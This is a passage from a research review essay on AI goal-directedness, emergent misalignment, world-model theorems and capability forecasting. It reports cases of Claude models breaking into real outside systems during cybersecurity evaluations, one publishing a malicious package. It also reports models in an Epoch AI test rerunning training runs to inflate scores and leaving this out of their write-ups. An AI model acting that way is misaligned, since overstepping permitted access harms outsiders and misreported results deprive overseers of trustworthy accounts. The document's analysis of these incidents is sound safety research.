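If a model deceives on 50% of prompts before fine-tuning and 60% after, Δ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average Δ over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and model size didn't explain the differences. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the prompts alone didn't cause the larger changes.

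The results at both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left many of its layers partly untouched, so its result may reflect incomplete training more than resistance to misalignment.

The original eight questions were a poor guide to how fine-tuning had changed the models. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions, but it raised the rate of discrimination (Δ = 0.18). Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Two models that look equally misaligned on these questions may therefore misbehave in quite different ways.

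### Whether to call it a goal

Emergent misalignment doesn't look much like maximizing a utility function, which is how pursuing a goal is defined in the theorems. Even on the questions that provoked it most, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. The standard tests score each answer separately, and a model can give a cruel answer without steering towards any particular outcome. A utility function invented to reward exactly what the model does, including its dependence on fishing trips, wouldn't help predict anything.

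Domingues and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model. Others emphasize what the data imply about intent, or properties of the training process itself. Each explanation rests on different models and datasets, so researchers haven't been able to test them against each other. Researchers also disagree about measurement. In a 2026 position paper, Vansh Gupta and colleagues found that reported rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual method doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

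For now, "character" or "disposition" is probably a better word than "goal". To justify "goal", researchers would have to show that a model's choices fit one utility function across many situations, as Brown and Young did for objects in a maze, and that the model finds other ways to reach the same result when its usual route is blocked.

Tom Everitt and colleagues measure one part of this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. Their tasks involve gathering information, making an effort to reason and carrying out plans, and separate subtasks measure the abilities each task needs. Suppose random choices would earn 20 points and a model's abilities should earn it 80, but it earns 65. It has then gained 45 of the 60 points it could have gained over random choice, or 75%. Most of the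 models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

This measure helps to distinguish models that lack an ability from models that have it but fail to use it, which test scores usually combine. But the researchers supply the goal, so the measure doesn't show what a model would pursue without one. A high score also isn't always desirable, since a model can pursue an instructed goal past the limits its developers intended.

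### Four cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a machine belonging to a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error.

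- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target after a timer shut the target down. It investigated whether the internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
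- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it, downloading and altering user records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it went on to break into an outside system.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three of these cases. Anthropic then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence separately, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

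The researchers then edited the records of the incidents and let each model continue from the edited version. The table shows how often each model carried on. The rates aren't comparable between models because the researchers measured different actions over different numbers of steps.

| Model | Change to the record | How often the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
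| | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | The company's details made to look fictitious | 100% |
| | Its reasoning made to begin by stating that the company was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the company was an established business | 67% |
| | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
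| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The signs of a real internet changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, they raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise, so only evidence about permission affected its behavior.

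These replays help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong model of the situation, as with the smoke-seeking alarm and the mistaken one. An agent that is only mistaken should stop once it has the facts. All three models stopped when the facts were plain enough, which counts against a settled aim of harming outsiders. But Mythos 5 ignored evidence that its own copies could interpret correctly, so missing information doesn't explain its behaviour either. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Tools for reading the models' activations gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

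The incidents can also be compared with the theorems about robust agents, though this comparison is an interpretation and not one of Anthropic's findings. The theorems assume that the agent is correctly told what has changed. Here the description was false, so the incidents neither confirm nor contradict the theorems. Mythos 5 and the research model lacked the ability to treat the description as a claim that might be wrong and to give enough weight to the evidence against it. The other two cases fit this interpretation less well, because Opus 4.7 was wrong about its permission and not about the internet, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated.

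Expected-utility models such as Bellot and colleagues' also treat an agent's beliefs and its goal as separate inputs to its decisions. If the goal of finishing a task changes how a model interprets evidence, the two are no longer separate, and an observer can't predict the model's choices by working out what the evidence should have led it to believe. The replays suggest that a model's own recent activity has a similar influence. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about which systems were in scope came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

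### What training may have contributed

Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training but did find a possible contributor. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that its models may have become inclined to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the assumption resembles a proxy goal, since it was harmless as long as every website was a mock-up, and training gave the model no chance to learn otherwise. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because such episodes became rarer as training went on.

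Another finding is easier to connect to the theory. Some of Anthropic's training environments contain tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and they reward the model only for accepting failure. These are distinguishing environments because the goals "complete the task" and "complete the task within its limits" lead to different behaviour in them. Anthropic left early versions out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a partly finished version of Mythos 5 with more such environments. This version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where higher is more biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

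Newer models also took harmful actions less often in a simulated hacking test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The test therefore can't show what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records of all four incidents for its own investigation.

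## What the results imply for forecasts of capability

Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend a trend in test scores. Forecasts can also start from the theorems about robust and general agents, which specify what an agent must have learned to cope with new environments or goals. If a training method can't supply that knowledge, it can't reliably produce the ability either. People have also drawn both more optimistic and more alarming conclusions from the theorems.

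### What the training data can identify

Richens and Everitt showed that if training data don't reveal which variable causes which, no training method can use those data alone to produce an agent that copes with every shift. Large language models first learn by predicting a fixed body of text, and some researchers have argued that this will leave them causally confused, however much data and computing power developers add.

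Their standard example involves shorts and ice cream (the numbers here are invented). Half the days in a town are sunny. On sunny days, 90% of people wear shorts and 80% buy ice cream. On cloudy days, 10% wear shorts and 10% buy ice cream. Clothing doesn't affect whether people buy ice cream. A model trained on data about clothes and purchases, but not the weather, learns that people in shorts buy ice cream 73% of the time and people in trousers 17% of the time. Those are good predictions for that town, but an ice cream seller who relied on them might give away shorts, which would not increase sales.

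Training on more varied data does not always help. In a second town, where only 20% of days are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 58% of the time. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns predicts 68%, which is wrong for both. To predict correctly, it needs either training data with the same mix as the place where it will be used, or an input that indicates which town it is in.

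*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that a model that acts needs to predict the effects of its interventions, P(X | do(A)), whereas training on a static dataset teaches it P(X | Y), so the labs may have been scaling the wrong thing. If so, forecasts that extrapolate from model and dataset size will overestimate how well the models act.

One reply is that text usually contains some clues to the weather, such as place names, dates and passing remarks, and a large network can learn to use them. Defenders of the argument answer that a network can guess at a hidden variable but can't confirm the guess without labels or interventions. Gregor Mendel, for example, worked out that peas carry hidden factors of inheritance by crossing plants, which is an intervention.

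Text also contains the results of other people's experiments. Most people know that the moon causes the tides because they read it or someone told them, not because they tested it. Sceptics respond that people spend their early years dropping things and seeing how their parents react, and that this gives them a grasp of causation that reading alone might not. Lampinen's agents learned by imitation how to experiment, which suggests that reading can teach quite a lot about causation. But text covers only what someone thought worth testing and writing down, so it probably contains little about how a particular factory responds when a manager changes the order of its machines.

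Agents with tools can run the missing experiment. For example, the seller could hand shorts to 20 customers and trousers to 20 others, on randomly chosen days. If clothing makes no difference, about 9 people in each group will buy ice cream. If clothing fully explains the difference in sales, about 15 people in shorts and 3 in trousers will. This experiment would show whether clothing affects sales, which a million more observations without intervention would not.

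So the limit becomes how quickly and cheaply a system can get new data by acting, rather than the data it starts with. A program runs in seconds, a drug trial takes years, and nobody can rerun a financial crisis. In mathematics and much of programming the problem hardly arises, because the rules are known, a proof checker or test suite can check each attempt, and no unobserved factors affect whether a proof is valid.

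This suggests that progress will be fast in domains where results are easy to check and slower where experiments are slow, expensive or forbidden. The available trends fit this forecast only loosely. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, a roughly tenfold increase per year, but notes that the tasks are all coding tasks. The labs also put disproportionate effort into coding, which would produce the same pattern even if the identifiability argument were wrong.

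The argument also gives a reason to distrust smooth extrapolation. If training on interaction removed a confusion that had limited performance on many tasks at once, ability could jump. But the extra training might only replace the first town's correlations with the second's, and the model would then do well only until it was used in a third town.

### Broad ability from narrow training

Emergent abilities are abilities that a system develops without being trained for them. Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could explain some of them. A system learns how its environment works because its training tasks require it, and can then use that knowledge for other tasks.

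The proof shows how small the set of training tasks could be. The paper's test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At about 50 either-or questions per combination, an agent would have to do well on roughly 100,000 instructions. A single sub-goal can be any set of state–action pairs, so there are more than 10³⁰ sub-goals even before any are combined in sequence. An agent that does well on the 100,000 instructions must know enough, in principle, to do well on all the others.

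But an agent could answer all of those 100,000 questions well and act at random on everything else. A questioner could extract the world model from the agent's choices, pass it to a planning program and get good policies for any instruction, while the agent itself remained useless outside its training. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Training may well favour agents that plan, but the theorem doesn't show this.

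Current systems often fail to use what they have learned. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on an ARC benchmark with the official harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions. When testers kept the reasoning and summarized the older material, the same model scored 38.3%. A forecaster who used the lower score to measure what the network had learned would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly three.

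A test by the research group Epoch AI comes closer to separating knowledge from use. Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

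Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% at equal running time. Sol's method also seems to be copied from existing ones. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and which showed signs of having memorized it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several disappointing experiments. Giving Fable 5 the text of the paper wasn't enough either. One technique is a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress that these models do far better than those of a year earlier, but this is a clear case of models having the relevant information and being unable to use it fully.

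Other results from Epoch show that broad ability arrives unevenly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. In the same issue, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and Epoch concluded that the models couldn't yet automate that work. The world-model explanation is compatible with both results, but it would also have been compatible with the reverse, so it isn't much use for predicting which ability will come next.

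### Domains that no one can model

Richens and colleagues also infer from their theorem that agents with a guaranteed level of performance over long horizons are effectively restricted to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan with them. If a general agent must have an accurate model of its environment, then training one is at least as hard as learning that model. This is difficult for real systems, which are open, complicated and full of hidden common causes, and data about them are limited. In other domains an agent has to learn as it goes, and the speed at which it can interact with the world limits how fast it improves.

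This is a limit on guarantees, and an agent without a guarantee can still do very well. Suppose the robot at the stiff door, which opens on 30% of pushes, acts as if the figure were 50%. A questioner offers it the usual either-or instructions with 25 pushes, so for every k from 0 to 24 it must bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. It should switch from "more" to "at most" at k = 7, but it switches at k = 12.

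| Questions | Robot's choice | Success rate compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 to 6 | Right | 100% |
| k = 7 | Wrong | 95% |
| k = 8 | Wrong | 48% |
| k = 9 | Wrong | 23% |
| k = 10 | Wrong | 11% |
| k = 11 | Wrong | 5% |
| k = 12 to 24 | Right | 100% |

The robot's model is badly wrong, and on one question the robot succeeds only a twentieth as often as it could. But averaged over all 25 questions, it does 87% as well as the best policy. The theorem implies that no robot with this model can do well on every question, but one could still do well on nearly all the questions anyone asks.

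The bound is also relative to the best possible policy. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day three months ahead, so the best policy for planning an outdoor wedding isn't very good, and an agent can match it with little knowledge. Richens and colleagues say the limit applies to any agent, natural or artificial. That includes people, who get by in politics and business with rules of thumb. An AI system with slightly better rules of thumb could outperform them in a domain that neither can model.

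Whether a domain is solvable depends on who is trying to solve it. For example, Richens and colleagues mention AI systems that already solve prediction problems in domains people can't yet model. The theorem also can't support a date for any level of ability, because it relates accuracy to performance but has no term for time, how fast a system gathers data, or how much computing power it uses.

### Research that speeds itself up

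AI research is a useful test of whether the pace of experiments limits progress, because it requires experiments and AI systems now do much of the work. METR studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR publicly estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

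The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to messier work. The identifiability argument predicts the fastest gains on tasks with clear answers, but these are also the easiest tasks to measure.

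Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Capability depends on training compute and on "compute multipliers", the better algorithms and architectures that researchers discover. Since compute has not sped up in the same way, the multipliers must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Discovering them takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

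rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiments)

With the same number of experiments, two to three times the rate requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

The square root matters for forecasts because it implies that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If every discovery needed a fixed number of experiments, ten times the labour would add nothing once researchers were running all the experiments they could. The theory of identifiability suggests something in between, at least when researchers don't already have data that determine the answer. They can work out which experiment would separate two hypotheses, as with the forty ice cream customers, but they still have to run it to learn the result.

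METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration in the next year. That is evidence against a hard limit for now, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. The theorems can't confirm or refute this extrapolation, but they do suggest looking for a slowdown in work whose experiments can't be run faster on a computer.

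### Whether capability outruns goals

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, can. He expects their alignment to fail to generalize along with their capabilities. His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced people who can travel to space but mostly don't try to have as many descendants as possible.

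A later refinement of the argument by other researchers separates it into distinct claims. Capabilities might generalize to many domains without doing so all at once or abruptly. Alignment techniques that work on weaker systems might or might not stop working, and people might or might not intervene. Even a gradual change could end badly if capabilities generalize far, the alignment techniques fail in some way, and nobody intervenes in time.

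Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, that alignment is likely to generalize further than capabilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it. For example, most readers can recognize a good novel without being able to write one. The text that language models learn from also contains a great deal about human values, so a model may learn what people want long before it can do much to bring it about.

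The theorems allow a more exact version of Soares's claim. Whatever an agent pursues, if it is wrong about a cause that matters for its utility, it will do badly by its own standard under some shift. An agent with low regret across shifts must therefore model those causes accurately. No comparable result shows that the agent's utility must match the one its developers intended. In the corridor game, the exit-seeking agent has to be right about draughts and exits, but it can be indifferent to coins.

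The same difference shows up after deployment. If draughts stop coming from exits, the exit-seeking agent will start missing exits, which gives it a reason to change its beliefs if it can learn. When it walks away from a coin, it hasn't failed at its own goal, so it has no similar reason to change that goal. Only its developers can correct the goal, and they have to notice the problem first.

The results support a weaker claim than the sharp left turn hypothesis in two ways. The theorems show what an agent must know if its capabilities generalize, but not that they will generalize. And Lemma 1 covers every agent that could score perfectly, however unlikely, so training runs that produce an agent with a wrong goal may be rare in practice.

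Millidge's side can reasonably reply that a more accurate model of the world includes a more accurate model of people, and so a better concept of the intended goal. Whether this helps depends on what the agent's utility refers to. Suppose a weaker system's idea of what its developers want is right in 80% of unusual situations, and a stronger system's is right in 95%. If the system's goal is to do what its developers want, its behaviour matches their wishes in 95% of those situations instead of 80%, with no further training. If it pursues a proxy that agrees with their wishes in 60% of those situations, the figure stays at 60%, and the stronger system is better at getting the wrong result in the other 40%.

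Training therefore has to include something that makes the agent act on the concept, such as accurate feedback in situations where following the concept and following the proxy require different actions. The order of learning may also help. A language model has read a great deal about people before developers begin to reward it, whereas a maze agent starts with no idea of what anyone wants. A goal that refers to an existing concept may be easier to learn than one that requires a new concept. Brown and Young's mazes offer some support for this, since their agents kept pursuing familiar features more easily than they learned new ones. But a language model also learns from its reading what evaluators overlook.

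Epoch's test gives a small example of models having a concept that did not govern their behaviour. Unable to make real progress, both Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the transcripts, both models recognized that this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but not knowing what would count as a false result doesn't explain it.

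Capability didn't outpace goals in this case, because the models failed at the research too. The researchers caught the problem because they checked every result. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about supervision. People who expect humans to keep checking and correcting AI systems' work tend to find Millidge's case more convincing, while those who expect the systems to work and learn on their own tend to favor Soares's. That fits the theory, since supervision supplies the corrections to the goal. The answer therefore depends partly on what developers decide, and on whether they can still check everything when research moves twice as fast.

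### A score that would measure regret

Even rapidly rising test scores don't settle these questions. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

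A benchmark score differs from regret under interventions in three ways. It is an average, so the robot at the stiff door would score about 82% despite failing almost completely on one question. It usually isn't compared with the score of the best possible policy, so 60% might be excellent or poor. Most importantly, benchmarks rarely change one mechanism of a task, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the system adapts. A model could therefore gain twenty points by handling more of the usual situations without getting better at adapting to changes.

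Richens and colleagues' experiments suggest a better quantity. They recorded the greatest depth of instruction at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. That measures how far ahead an agent can work reliably in one fixed environment. To cover changed environments, testers could take a simulator, alter one mechanism at a time, and compute for each change σ

δ_σ = 1 − (agent's success rate) / (best achievable success rate)

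The quantity to forecast would then be

H(k, q) = the greatest depth at which δ_σ ≤ k for at least a share q of the changes

Suppose one agent loses 10% under each of 100 changes, and another is perfect under 90 of them and fails completely under the other 10. Both average 90%. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.95, the first agent passes at that depth and the second doesn't.

Testers would need to try only 59 randomly chosen changes. If an agent stays within the limit on all of them, testers can be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 95% of the whole set, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Forecasters could estimate, for example, the probability that some model released by the end of 2027 will pass at a depth of 50 in a simulated warehouse, with changes that its developers have never seen.

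Testers could run each change twice, once with a description of it and once without, to measure how much of the agent's regret comes from failing to notice the change. They could also score the same behaviour against a likely proxy. If regret is high for the intended utility and low for the proxy, the agent's goal has misgeneralized. If regret is high for both, the agent may simply be incompetent, or it may be pursuing something the testers haven't thought of. Soares and Millidge could then make testable predictions about how both scores will change from one generation of models to the next.

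The main obstacle is that testers can calculate the best achievable success rate only in simulators simple enough to solve. In richer ones, they would have to use the best performance on record, and would underestimate regret wherever nobody has yet done well, just as the editing adversary underestimated it in the maze with keys and chests. Developers could also train on the simulator, so each round of testing would need new changes. And a warehouse whose mechanisms change one at a time still differs greatly from a deployment that brings in objects and actions the simulator never contained.
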